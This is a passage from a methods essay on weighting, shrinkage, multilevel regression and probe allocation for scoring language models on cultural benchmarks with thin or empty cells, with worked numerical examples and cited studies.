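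For a cluster of m items that all have similarity k to one another and none to anything else, the weights add up to m / (1 + (m − 1) × k). This is the effective number of probes from the clustering formula, with k in place of ρ. The method therefore counts a cluster as the equivalent number of independent probes, provided that similarity in wording equals correlation in marks. With k = 0.5, the 117 founding dates would together count for about as much as two ordinary questions. If the other 245 Global South questions were all distinct, the founding dates' share of the reweighted score would fall from 16% to 0.4%.

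Researchers should compute similarities between probes only within each cell, then rescale the weights to add up to the cell's target share. Otherwise a probe about weddings in region D would lose weight because region A has many probes about weddings.

Lin and Lin tested the method on whole benchmarks rather than single probes. They ranked 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, then ranked them again after adding four copies of one benchmark. They repeated this for eight benchmarks. With inverse-density weights, the average model moved 0.63 places, or 0.96 when the copies had reworded descriptions. With equal weights, it moved 1.95 places. The inverse-density weights made the rankings less sensitive to duplicates but no better at predicting results on held-out benchmarks.

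Lin and Lin also give a reason to doubt the assumption that similar probes give similar results. On a separate set of 143 tasks, they checked whether tasks with similar descriptions had correlated results after accounting for each model's overall ability. They found no clear association (0.014, interval −0.028 to 0.061). Questions about founding dates have far more in common than most of those tasks, but the result still favors a narrow bandwidth, so that only near-copies count as similar. Two questions about funerals in the same country may share most of their words but test quite different knowledge.

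Inverse-density weighting can shift rankings more than equal weighting does when models answer different items. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original benchmark also had scores on its copies, the average model moved 0.76 places with inverse-density weights and 0.68 with equal weights. If a model has no scores on the copies, the original and its copies together get less weight than intended. Computing the density separately over each model's own items cut the movement to 0.15. This could matter in a cultural test if models refuse different probes, though separate densities would also give two models different weights on the same test.

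Sharing weight among similar probes helps when a cell has varied probes but one group is overrepresented. If all ten probes in region D concern New Year, there are no probes on other subjects to shift the weight to.

### Selection that depends on the answers

Someone reading the probe set can detect clusters and wrong labels. But if the chance of including a probe depends on how well a model does on it, reading the set may not reveal the problem.

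Kawano, Li and Parker, in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated this problem with PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people rated 68,371 responses from language models on a scale of 1 to 100. The researchers divided the responses into 63 cells by model and type of conversation. They knew the true average in each cell because every response has a rating. They then drew samples in which responses that participants had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as those participants had chosen, and calculated averages and 95% intervals as if the samples were random.

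Participants rated the responses they chose 81.7 on average and the others 54.1, so the sample averages were too low. In samples of 5%, the correlation between a response's rating and its inclusion was only about 0.03 in magnitude. Yet as the samples grew, the bias persisted and the share of intervals that contained the true average fell well below 95%. Kawano and his co-authors call this an instance of the big data paradox, which the statistician Xiao-Li Meng summed up as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

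Suppose selection makes a cell's score three percentage points too high and the marks have a standard deviation of 0.5. A 95% interval then contains the true score about 91% of the time with 100 probes, about half the time with 1,000, and almost never with 10,000.

PRISM contains ratings of ordinary conversations, and the researchers introduced the selection deliberately, so the simulation doesn't show how common the problem is in cultural tests. But test builders often select probes for reasons related to the scores. OpenAI chose questions for SimpleQA partly because GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 struggled with them. When Haas and colleagues removed duplicates, they favoured questions that three other models had all answered wrongly. Weighting by cell can't correct for this selection, because it treats all the probes in a cell alike.

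The three statisticians recommend drawing evaluation items at random with known probabilities. The builder can do this for cultural probes whenever there are more candidates than places. If region D has 40 acceptable drafts and room for ten, a random draw makes the ten represent the 40, but the builder must still judge whether the 40 represent the region.

### Checks inside a cell

The most useful check is to read the probes in every heavily weighted cell. In the labelling example, region D has 40 probes, and anyone who knows the region could pick out the 30 that don't belong there in about an hour. Reading a cell's probes also shows whether they are all about New Year.

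For larger cells, the builder can count how many separate sources, templates and contributors the probes come from, provided these were recorded when the probes were written. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. Software can find clusters that nobody recorded. Haas and colleagues kept one SimpleQA question per source page, which left 3,095 of the 4,326. They removed another 224 with an embedding similarity above 0.77, and 207 more after manually reviewing pairs with a word-overlap score above 0.4. Those cutoffs suit their benchmark and embedding model, so other builders should set their own by looking at pairs near the cutoff.

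Removing all these questions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score only from 55.1 to 54.4. Redundancy can go unnoticed in an overall score, so the builder has to look for its effect within each cell, for example by leaving out each cluster in turn and recalculating the cell's score. In the invented SimpleQA example, dropping the founding-date questions would raise the Global South score from 0.37 to 0.50, which shows that the score depended heavily on one kind of question.

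Probes should be checked for format as well as topic. Each GYROval scenario offers two options, and a model's score is the share of its choices at one end of a value dimension. That end was the second option in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a word-based rule could identify it, so a model that tends to pick the second option would seem to hold particular values. Asking each question in both orders removes this risk but doubles the number of questions. Didenko and colleagues kept the order fixed in the main run after a pilot found no large order effects, but the pilot's size and results are missing from their records.

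A builder can also have two people or two generators write probes for the same cell independently and compare the scores. A large gap means that at least one set doesn't represent the cell, but agreement is weak evidence that both sets do if the writers overlook the same things. The comparison also needs more probes than cells with sparse coverage usually have. If each writer supplies ten probes and the true score is near 0.50, the gap must be about 44 points before it can be distinguished from chance.

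## Stabilising scores from thin cells

When a cell has only ten probes and the researcher can't get more, they can reduce the noise it adds by giving the cell less weight or by borrowing information from other cells. Both methods bring back some of the bias that weighting removed, so each is worthwhile only if it lowers the mean squared error.

### Capping the weights

The simplest remedy is to cap the weights. In the four-region example with equal target shares, each probe about region D has a weight of 25. With a cap of 10, D's ten probes count for 100 instead of 250, while the other regions still count for 250 each. D's share of the composite score falls from 25% to 100/850, or about 12%. The 13 percentage points that D loses go to regions with an average score of 0.70, which is 0.20 higher than D's, so the cap biases the composite upward by 0.132 × 0.20 = 0.026.

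The last column of the table uses the nearly flat scores from earlier (0.76, 0.75, 0.74 and 0.72).

| Method | D's share of the score | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error | Same, nearly flat scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped weights | 25% | 0 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Weights capped at 10 | 12% | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.037 | 0.024 |
| Weights capped at 5 | 6% | 0.038 | 0.021 | 0.043 | 0.020 |
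| C and D merged | 5% | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Plain mean | 1% | 0.099 | 0.014 | 0.100 | 0.018 |

With the original scores, the cap of 5 does no better than no cap. The cap of 10 lowers the variance from 1,790 to 660 millionths and adds 701 millionths of squared bias. Tightening the cap to 5 lowers the variance by only another 208 millionths, because much of the rest comes from region C. But it adds another 706 millionths of squared bias, because squared bias grows with the square of the share that region D loses.

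The best cap for these scores is about 14, with an error of 0.035, but finding it requires knowing the true scores. For the nearly flat scores, a cap of 5 works better than a cap of 10. The right cap therefore depends on how different D is from the other regions, which can't be determined from ten probes.

Researchers usually rely on rules of thumb instead. *Health estimate differences between six independent web surveys* caps weights at 10, which it calls moderate. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a study of consumer panels simulated by language models, sets weights outside the 1st and 99th percentiles to the nearer of those two values. *Developing survey weights to ensure representativeness in a national, matched cohort study*, a British study of Long Covid in children, caps weights at the median plus three times the interquartile range, then rescales them to their original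 sum.

Rules based on the distribution of the weights can fail badly when a few cells hold most of the probes. In the example, the Long Covid rule gives a cap of 1.7, because at least three-quarters of the probes have a weight of 0.83 or less. This cap also cuts the weight of region C, and the error rises to 0.062. The percentile rule is unstable because D's probes are exactly 1% of the set. Depending on how the software defines a percentile, the cap could be anything from 2.8 to 24.8.

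A cap often makes little difference in a survey of people. In *Methodology of the Discrimination in the United States survey*, trimming changed nearly all the main results by less than 1 percent and none by more than 3 percent. A test builder can check this by calculating the composite score with and without the cap. In the example, the cap of 10 raises the expected score from 0.650 to 0.676, a large enough change to matter.

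Capping can even reduce bias when a model has estimated the weights. In one simulation in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, logistic regression produced the weights, and trimming them at the 87th percentile cut the bias from 30.3% to 6.5%. The regression fit the simulated data poorly, so some of the largest weights were probably wrong. Trimming beyond the best level increased the bias substantially. Inverse-coverage weights come from exact counts, so they have no estimation errors for a cap to correct.

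### Merging cells

A researcher can also merge a thin cell with a similar one. If C and D become one cell, it has 100 probes and a target share of 0.50, so each probe has a weight of 5. The plain average within the merged cell then gives C nine times the weight of D.

Vandendijck, Faes and Hens (2016), in *Prevalence and trend estimation from observational data with highly variable post-stratification weights*, describe capping as a special case of merging. After capping, they scale up only the uncapped weights, so the capped weights stay at the cap. With a cap of 5, D gets 5% of the composite score, the same share as when C and D are merged. But capping spreads D's lost share over all three other regions, whose average score is 0.70, while merging gives it all to C, whose score is 0.60. The bias is the lost share times the difference from D's score, which is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.040 with capping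 and 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.020 with merging.

Merging has the lowest error in the example only because C is a good match for D. Merging D with B would give an error of 0.050, and merging it with A would give 0.074. D's own average has a standard error of 0.16, which is too large to guide the choice of partner. The researcher has to use other information, such as a shared language or earlier results for related countries, and should choose the partner before scoring any model.

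Vandendijck and colleagues divided the respondents to an online flu survey in Flanders into 18 age groups. Some groups had so few respondents that the weights ranged from 0.46 to 35.70. Because age groups have an order, a small one can naturally be merged with a neighbour. Countries have no such order, and merging two of them treats their cultures as interchangeable. Merging D with another country would also remove the separate score for D, where the model does worst.

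### Shrinkage and the Fay–Herriot model

Merging cells fixes in advance how much each estimate depends on data from other cells, however noisy the estimate is. Shrinkage instead pulls each cell's estimate toward a common value, and pulls noisier estimates further. The standard version comes from the statisticians Robert Fay and Roger Herriot, who used it in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places from census data.

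Their model has two parts. The observed average in cell h is the true score plus sampling error, and the true score is a shared mean plus the cell's own departure from it:

y_h = μ_h + e_h, where e_h has variance d_h

μ_h = m + v_h, where v_h has variance σ².

Suppose the researcher estimates μ_h by giving a weight of λ to the cell's own average and 1 − λ to the shared mean. The expected squared error is

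λ² × d_h + (1 − λ)² × σ².

The first term is noise from the cell's few probes, and the second is the error from treating the cell as typical. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ × d_h = (1 − λ) × σ², so the best weight is

γ_h = σ² / (σ² + d_h).

γ ranges from near zero, where the estimate moves most of the way to the shared mean, to near one, where it hardly moves. It is higher when the cells differ more from one another or the cell being estimated has more probes.

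For region D, d is 0.25/10 = 0.025. Suppose the other three regions' true scores have a mean of 0.70 and a variance of 0.01, and we use these as the shared mean and σ². Then γ is 0.01/0.035 = 0.29, and an observed average of 0.50 becomes 0.29 × 0.50 + 0.71 × 0.70 = 0.64.

| Region | Sampling variance (d) | Weight on own average (γ) | Own average | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0003 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
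| B | 0.0007 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.0027 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.0250 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Shrinkage would reduce the typical error from 0.158 to 0.085 across many regions with ten probes each, if the model is right. But it reduces the error for a particular cell only if the cell's true score is within √(2σ² + d) of the shared mean (0.21 here). Region D's true score is 0.20 from the mean, so its typical error falls only from 0.158 to 0.150.

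Shrinkage makes the composite score slightly worse, raising its expected value from 0.650 to 0.690 and its root mean squared error from 0.042 to 0.044. The thin cells are also the low-scoring ones, so nearly all the estimates that move go up, and little of the error cancels in the composite. The link between coverage and scores that biased the plain mean therefore biases the shrunk estimates too. Vandendijck and colleagues note that a model of this kind gives the plain mean when σ² is zero and the post-stratified mean when σ² is unlimited. A researcher who needs only the composite score may do better with a moderate cap or a sensible merger, and shrinkage is more useful for the scores of individual cells.

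Researchers must also estimate σ² and d from the data. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, estimate σ² by taking each cell's squared distance from its predicted value, subtracting its sampling variance, and averaging over the cells. If the result is negative, they use zero. With four regions, this estimate is very noisy for the same reason that Cochran's similar correction is.

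If a model answers all ten of region D's probes correctly, the estimate of d is zero, so γ is one and the formula applies no shrinkage where it is most needed. One simple remedy is to calculate d from the shared mean instead of the cell's own marks, which gives 0.70 × 0.30/10 = 0.021 for region D.

### When an unusual culture looks typical

The table of shrunk estimates shows the main objection to shrinkage. The model does worst on region D, but D's shrunk estimate is higher than C's. A developer using these estimates to decide which region to improve first would choose C. If a cultural test is meant to find where a model fails, shrinkage can hide those failures because it assumes every region is roughly typical.

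Confidence intervals only partly solve the problem. The model's 95% interval for D, 0.48 to 0.81, includes the true score of 0.50. But such intervals contain the true score 95% of the time only on average over all regions. For a region as far from the mean as D, they would contain it about 69% of the time.

Yavuz and Kaplan (2026) demonstrate this in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* with simulated results from an American mathematics test. They estimated average scores for ethnic groups within states where the sample had fewer than 62 students from the group, the test's minimum for publishing a group's results. A standard model assumed the gaps between groups were the same in every state. Its 95% intervals contained the true average 72% of the time in the ten most typical states, but only 50% of the time in the ten most unusual. For Asian students in Alaska, who numbered about 26 in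 the average sample, the figure was 2%.

#### Using cell-level predictors

The objection is weaker if the researcher replaces the shared mean with a prediction for each cell. The prediction might use the amount of training text in the region's languages or the scores of earlier models on the same region. If the prediction for region D is 0.55 and the variance of the true scores around the predictions is 0.0025, then γ is 0.09 and the shrunk estimate is 0.55, much closer to the true score than 0.64.

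A predictor based on earlier models can still hide a new model's failure. If the earlier models all did well on region D and the new one does badly, the predictor pulls the new model's score for that region up. Predicting from text volume has a similar weakness, because there may be plenty of text about a region that repeats outsiders' mistakes.

#### Borrowing only from related cells

The researcher can also pull D toward related regions only. If C is the only related region, the target is 0.60 and the estimate for D becomes 0.57, with the same σ² as before. But σ² is hard to estimate from small groups. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* groups cells by a taxonomy and models each cell's score as the sum of a prediction, a group effect and a cell effect. The model estimates the variance between groups from the data. If the groups hardly differ, this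 estimate is near zero and the model borrows from all cells alike.

Yavuz and Kaplan instead let each effect vary between places by its own amount. In their simulation, this model's intervals contained the true average 93% of the time in both typical and unusual states. They also applied both models to the 2018 PISA mathematics results of native and immigrant students in 78 countries. Among countries with enough students to compare, first-generation immigrants ranged from 96 points ahead of native students to 91 points behind. The model that assumed one gap for all countries gave intervals about 6 points wide for groups of up to 30 students. Only 34% of these overlapped the intervals from the groups' own data, compared with 97% when the gap could vary by country.

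The flexible model's intervals averaged 79 points wide, and wide intervals overlap more easily. But its estimates were also closer to the groups' own averages, differing by 33 points against 79 for the other model. A standard multilevel model with country-specific effects did about as well, so the improvement came from letting the effects vary rather than from the particular method. For a cultural test, this suggests letting the gap between topics, such as food and religion, differ between regions.

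This flexibility increases error in nearly empty cells. For groups with an average of three or fewer students in unusual states, the flexible model was wrong by 22 points on average, compared with 8 for the standard one. Yavuz and Kaplan point out that their simulation placed these groups close to the overall mean, which favoured heavy shrinkage. The standard model would have done worse on a very small group that was truly unusual, but neither model would have had enough data to estimate such a group well.

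#### Publishing both estimates

The easiest reply is to publish the unshrunk estimate beside the shrunk one. For region D, the report would give the 0.50 from its own ten probes next to the shrunk estimate of 0.64, each with its interval. Readers can see from the 14-point gap how much the other regions influence the estimate, and the test builder can see where new probes would be most useful. This should be routine, because it takes no extra work and the other two replies can both fail without anyone noticing. However, the unshrunk interval, from about 0.19 to 0.81, is too wide to show by itself that the model being tested does badly on D.

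### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

While the Fay–Herriot model uses one average per cell, multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) uses the individual marks, so it can combine several classifications, such as region, topic and question format. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little introduced MRP in 1997 to estimate opinion in small groups, and pollsters now use it to forecast results in individual constituencies.

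Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, divides the method into a prediction step and an averaging step. For a cultural test, the whole procedure would be as follows:

1. Model the chance of a correct answer from the features of the probe. A simple model for right-or-wrong marks is: log-odds of a correct answer = overall level + effect of region + effect of topic. The effects of all the regions come from a common distribution, as do the effects of the topics, so the model shrinks the effect of a region with few probes toward zero.
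2. Predict the accuracy for every combination of region and topic. If the overall level is 0.85, the effect of region D is −0.40 and the effect of funerals is −0.50, the log-odds are −0.05, which is an accuracy of 0.49. The calculation works even if the test contains no probe about funerals in region D.
3. Average the predictions, weighting each combination by its target share.
4. Repeat the prediction and the averaging with many plausible values of the effects. The spread of the resulting scores gives an interval for the composite.

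MRP can correct very uneven samples. It was used to estimate support in the 2012 American presidential election from a survey of Xbox users, 93% of whom were men, and the adjusted estimates agreed with polls based on representative samples. The method still needed some women and older people in the sample to estimate how those groups would vote. A cell without probes has no such data, so its predicted score relies entirely on the assumption that the effects of region and topic combine as specified in the regression. If a language model answers questions about a region's food well but cannot answer any about its funerals, the predicted score for funerals will be too high.

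#### When only marginal target shares are known

The averaging step needs a target share for every combination. Researchers often know only the totals for each classification, as in the earlier example of a company with separate logs for regions and topics. Marbach describes the same difficulty with census tables, which often omit detailed combinations to protect privacy. The easiest solution is to leave out the classifications that can't be combined, but the model then loses useful predictors. Otherwise, researchers fill in the table by assuming independence and multiplying the shares, by raking a table from another source until it matches the totals, or by predicting the missing classification from the ones they know. All three methods rely on assumptions about how the classifications are related.

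Marbach proposes finding the lowest and highest scores possible with shares that match the totals. The score is a sum of the cell predictions weighted by their shares, and the totals are linear constraints on those shares, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find both limits exactly.

The earlier raking example, in which each region and each topic carries half of the weight, shows how this works. If Western food has a share of a, the totals require shares of 0.5 − a for Western family life, 0.5 − a for food elsewhere and a for family life elsewhere. With the model's scores from that example, in the same order, the composite score is

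0.90a + 0.70(0.5 − a) + 0.40(0.5 − a) + 0.60a = 0.55 + 0.40a.

Since a can range from 0 to 0.5, the score can range from 0.55 to 0.75. The figures from independence (0.650) and raking (0.688) both lie in this range, and the totals provide no reason to prefer either. The range would shrink to a single value if the gap between food and family life were the same in both regions.

Marbach found a similar pattern when he estimated support for four Swiss referendums in 26 cantons. The ranges were narrow when the model had no interactions between party preference and the other variables, and much wider when it did. In a cultural test, letting the effect of topic vary by region, as Yavuz and Kaplan's results support, also makes the composite more sensitive to unknown shares. The range does not include sampling error, and Marbach warns against using its midpoint as a default. Researchers can avoid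 the uncertainty about shares by setting a target for every combination in advance, which is usually possible when the purpose of the test determines the shares.

### Tests on language-model benchmarks

Two studies have tested shrinkage on language model scores, but neither used cultural cells. Both repeatedly drew small samples from large sets of scored answers and compared the estimates from each sample with the result on the full set.

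Fogliato and colleagues tested four small models on a range of benchmarks, with cells defined mostly by topic or task. They predicted each cell's accuracy with a regression and combined the prediction with the cell's own average, using the formula for γ above. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes because the data determine the amount of shrinkage. On multiple-choice questions, the combined estimates had a mean squared error that was on average 30% lower than that of the cells' own averages and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. The intervals were about 20% narrower and in most cases still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. The main exception was BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks in which most cells were large enough for their own averages to be precise. On its text-generation tasks, those averages had a slightly lower error than the combined estimates.

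Most of the regression's predictive power came from each model's overall accuracy and its confidence in its answers, and little came from information about the tasks. The predictions for a given model were therefore similar across tasks, so the combined estimates mostly pulled small cells toward that model's average. Such shrinkage would make an unusual culture look typical, even if it lowered the average error.

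Kawano, Li and Parker separated the effects of pooling and prediction in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 task types from five benchmarks, using samples of 10% of the 9,324 questions, or about 27 per task type. They repeated the test 100 times. Their best predictor was the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had answered each question correctly.

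| Method, with each step added to the last | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Each task type's own average | 0.082 |
| Shrinkage toward a shared mean | 0.080 |
| Adjusting each sample for the difficulty of its questions | 0.072 |
| Predicting each task type's score from its average difficulty | 0.061 |
| Grouping the task types by benchmark | 0.059 |

Pooling alone barely helped, probably because phi-4's accuracy varied so much between task types that γ was close to one. With ten probes per cell instead of 27, pooling would have a larger effect, which could either reduce or increase the error. The full method reduced the root mean squared error by 28%. Fogliato and colleagues found a 30% reduction in mean squared error, which is only about a 16% reduction in root mean squared error.

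The cell-level predictor gave the largest single improvement. This supports the reply that shrinkage should use predictors, but a cultural test may not have one this good. Adjusting a sample for difficulty also requires a larger bank of questions of known difficulty, which a test builder would have only after running earlier models on a large pool of draft questions. Without that adjustment or the grouping, shrinking each task type's average toward the score predicted from difficulty gave an error of 0.067.

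A predictor that works well on individual questions may be less useful for whole cells. Kawano, Li and Parker also tried the answers of two earlier models as predictors, one specialised in mathematics and one general. Both correlated about equally with phi-4's results on individual questions, but shrinking toward scores predicted from the general model's averages lowered the error to 0.072, compared with 0.078 for the specialist's. The specialist did well on mathematics but poorly on following instructions, so its averages were a poor guide to which tasks were hard. An earlier model trained mainly on Chinese or Arabic text could be a misleading predictor of cultural scores for the same reason.

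The three statisticians also tested the method on PRISM, the conversation ratings they had used to simulate biased selection. This time they drew 10% of the ratings at random within each of the 63 cells. In the quarter of cells with the least precise averages, the 95% intervals averaged 15 points wide on a scale from 1 to 100. Adjusting for predictors narrowed them to 12 points, and adding shrinkage narrowed them to 7. Across all cells and repeated samples, the shrunk intervals still contained the true average about 94% of the time.

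Some of that gain depended on information that a test builder wouldn't have. One predictor was whether the participant had chosen the response, which is closely related to the rating. Even the smallest PRISM cell contributed about 42 ratings to a sample, roughly four times region D's ten probes.

More structure didn't always help. Grouping the PRISM cells by language model lowered the error when the only predictor was another model's guess at the rating, but raised it once the predictors also described the response. Kawano, Li and Parker therefore recommend choosing the method by cross-validation, in which the researcher repeatedly sets aside part of the sample and tests each method against it. Their corrected version of cross-validation overstated the chosen method's error by only 7% on PRISM, whereas the uncorrected version made it look four times too large. But cross-validation needs enough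 probes to divide, and splitting region D's ten probes into the five parts they used would leave two in each.

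## Generating new probes for thin and empty cells

A weight multiplies the marks in a cell, so it does nothing for a cell that has none. The model's score there could be anything the scale allows. If marks run from 0 to 1 and the empty cells have a combined target share of W₀, the composite score lies between

Σ_h W_h × ȳ_h and Σ_h W_h × ȳ_h + W₀,

where the sums run over the cells that do have probes. An empty cell with a target share of 0.2 therefore leaves the composite uncertain by 0.2, and adding probes to other cells doesn't narrow that range.

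If the four-region example had no probes about region D, the other regions would contribute 0.525 and the composite could be anywhere from 0.525 to 0.775, a range 0.25 wide. In the earlier grid of 1,900 cells, at least 900 are empty, so under equal shares the range is at least 0.47 wide.

The range doubles when a researcher compares two models, because either model could score higher in the empty cell. In the example, regions A to C add 0.020 more to the first model's composite than to the second's. Without a score for D, the first model's overall lead could be anything from −0.23 to 0.27. The range also doubles when the score is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

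Assumptions can narrow the range. If every question has four options, random guessing would score about 0.25, which can serve as the lower limit for D. The researcher may also be confident that the model does no better on D than on A, where it scores 0.80. The composite then lies between 0.588 and 0.725. But the lower limit can fail if the wrong options include popular stereotypes, since a model that picks them can score below chance.

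A researcher with an empty cell can narrow the claim, predict the missing score from other cells or write new probes. Narrowing the claim is honest if the score is relabeled to match. The average over regions A, B and C is 0.70, which is correct for those three but five points higher than the figure for all four. A test builder who always drops empty cells will tend to drop the cells where models do worst. Prediction works as a stopgap, but only new probes provide evidence about region D.

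### Where new probes reduce the error most

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed how to divide a sample among strata so that the overall average has the smallest possible variance. Each stratum's sample should be proportional to its share of the population multiplied by the standard deviation within it. For probes, this means

n_h proportional to W_h × σ_h.

In a new test with the four regions, A would get 22% of the probes, B 25%, C 26% and D 27%. These shares are close to equal because the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong mark stays between 0.4 and 0.5 for any accuracy from 0.2 to 0.8, so the researcher can plan the allocation without knowing the scores. A set of 1,000 probes divided this way would have a standard error of 0.015, compared with 0.042 for the actual set with equal target shares.

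Most builders already have a lopsided set, and they can't turn probes about A into probes about D. They need to know where the next probe helps most. Adding one to cell h reduces the variance of the composite by

W_h² × σ_h² × (1/n_h − 1/(n_h + 1)), which is roughly (W_h × σ_h / n_h)².

The next probe should therefore go to the cell with the largest value of W_h × σ_h / n_h. The value is 0.0125 for D, 0.0014 for C, 0.0004 for B and 0.0002 for A. An empty cell always comes first, because its n_h is zero.

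| Ninety new probes | Standard error of the composite |
|---|---|
| None added | 0.042 |
| All in A | 0.042 |
| All in B | 0.042 |
| All in C | 0.041 |
| All in D | 0.020 |
| 86 in D and 4 in C | 0.020 |

The last row shows the best division, but it is less than 0.0001 better than putting all ninety in D. Region D should get every new probe until it has about 92, after which new probes should be split between C and D. The builder wouldn't need to add another probe to region A until they had added about 1,770 elsewhere.

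#### Cost and human labour

Probes about D may cost more, because people who can check them are harder to find. If a probe in cell h costs c_h, the next probe should go to the cell where W_h × σ_h / (n_h × √c_h) is largest. Suppose a probe about D costs four times as much as one about C. For the price of ninety probes about D, the builder could instead get 72 about D and 71 about C, but this would lower the standard error only from 0.020 to 0.019, so even a fourfold difference in price is a weak reason to neglect D.

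Published costs are moderate. Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, spent more than $3,000 on about 3,000 questions written by native speakers of Indonesian and Sundanese, or roughly a dollar each. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, paid $1,744 for 1,242 answers to English reading questions. Three people answered each question, so the cost was about $4 per question. At similar rates, ninety checked probes would cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the time needed to find the checkers.

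Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, worked out how to divide human respondents among survey questions that a language model can also answer cheaply. Their rule makes the number of respondents for question q proportional to

√(w_q × A_q / c_q),

where w_q is the question's importance, c_q is the cost of a response and A_q is the variance that remains after the best use of the model's predictions. With W_h² as the importance, this is Neyman's rule again, except that A_q replaces the plain variance σ². Human effort should go where the model's predictions are least informative, which is not always where people's answers vary most.

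In simulations based on two surveys, the method reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% and 10.5%, compared with giving every question the same number of respondents and ignoring the model. Most of the gain came from moving respondents between questions. In the second survey, an American election study, the best weight for the model's predictions was zero for 40 of the 133 questions. Equal numbers per question were already a sensible starting point, so these gains are much smaller than in the four-region example, where ninety well-placed probes cut the variance by 79%.

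### A procedure for filling the gaps

The builder first lists the cells in order of W_h × σ_h / n_h, which requires a reliable count of the probes in each. Classifying by topic is difficult. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) sorted 277 cultural benchmarks into a detailed taxonomy and reported an average Jaccard agreement between annotators (the number of labels two people both chose divided by the number that either chose) of 0.43. When any shared label counted as agreement, the figure was 0.89. A gap in a narrow topic may therefore reflect one person's labelling, and a second person should confirm it before anyone pays for new probes.

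The next step is to find source material outside the model. *CultureSynth* (2025) did this with software. It combined five library classifications from different cultures into a list of topics and had a language model expand the list into keywords. It then retrieved facts about each keyword and had a model write questions from those facts.

The source of a probe affects how hard it is for a model. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) found that language models did much worse on Japanese quiz questions when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while people did about equally well with or without one. Probes based only on Wikipedia would therefore overstate what a model knows about a region. Local newspapers, school textbooks, recorded interviews and questions from community forums are better sources, especially for customs that no encyclopedia covers.

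The builder can then generate more drafts than the cell needs, preferably with several models and from a list of topics drawn up by local people. The builder should record each draft's source and template, because probes that share a template provide less information than the same number of independent probes. Software can remove near-copies. *CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a method for producing cultural training data, dropped drafts with a semantic similarity above 0.85 to one already selected.

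People from the culture should then check every remaining draft. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) lists faults to look for, including questions with several right answers because customs differ between areas, unnatural phrasing and wrong options that are too easy to spot. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) adds another check by asking reviewers whether a question needs local knowledge. Its native speakers earned $15 an hour and spent about two hours on each subset.

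Reviewers often disagree, even about facts. In *TALES* (2025), which tested generated questions about Indian cultures, 82% of participants agreed on the correctness of the answers and 78% on the presence of a cultural element. If people dispute a question because customs differ within the region, the builder should rewrite it to name the area or group it concerns. Dropping such questions, as the Igbo benchmark did with disputed drafts when revision failed, would leave only customs that everyone shares. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark in eleven languages, warns that expanding it without human validation could flatten cultural variation, and a strict rule about agreement could have the same effect.

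After scoring the accepted probes, the researcher recomputes all the weights. With ninety new probes about D, the weight of each D probe falls from 25 to 2.7, and Kish's effective sample size rises from 138 to 613.

### When the generator knows least about the empty cells

A cell is often thin because the generator's training data has little about it. Using the same kind of model to write ninety more probes may then produce easy questions or questions based on stereotypes. If the tested model was trained on similar text, it may give the stereotyped answer and be marked correct.

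If the ninety new probes about D have an expected score of 0.65 instead of 0.50, the region's average becomes

(10 × 0.50 + 90 × 0.65) / 100 = 0.635,

and the composite is too high by 0.25 × 0.135 = 0.034. Its typical error is then 0.039, compared with 0.020 for fair probes and 0.042 for the original ten. Most of the gain has disappeared. If the new probes are too easy by more than about 17 points, the builder would have done better to leave the cell alone.

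Generating more of these easy probes doesn't solve this. With 900 instead of 90, the typical error would rise slightly, to 0.040, even though the calculated standard error would fall to 0.016.

#### Generated questions are often easier

Putri and colleagues ran the closest test of this problem. They listed 150 concepts in each of five categories, such as food and history. Twelve native speakers from Java and Bali wrote questions about these concepts in Indonesian or Sundanese, a regional language with 34 million speakers. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, wrote questions about the same concepts, and the researchers checked 300 of its questions by hand.

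| GPT-4 Turbo's output | Indonesian | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without errors | 69% | 51% |
| Sets of answer options without errors | 93% | 59% |
| Options in the wrong language | 0% | 32% |

The generated questions were worse in the language with less training text, as expected from the circularity argument. They were also shallower than the human-written ones. Given the word for crackers, local writers asked about a particular regional kind, while GPT-4 Turbo generated a question about the main ingredient of crackers in general. Language models generally scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, although the gap was smaller for the strongest models.

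Putri and colleagues found that correcting the language errors in generated questions made little difference to scores, which is a reason to doubt that proofreading can fix easy probes. Their experiment dates from late 2023. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes in Sundanese, but it is less clear that they generate deeper questions.

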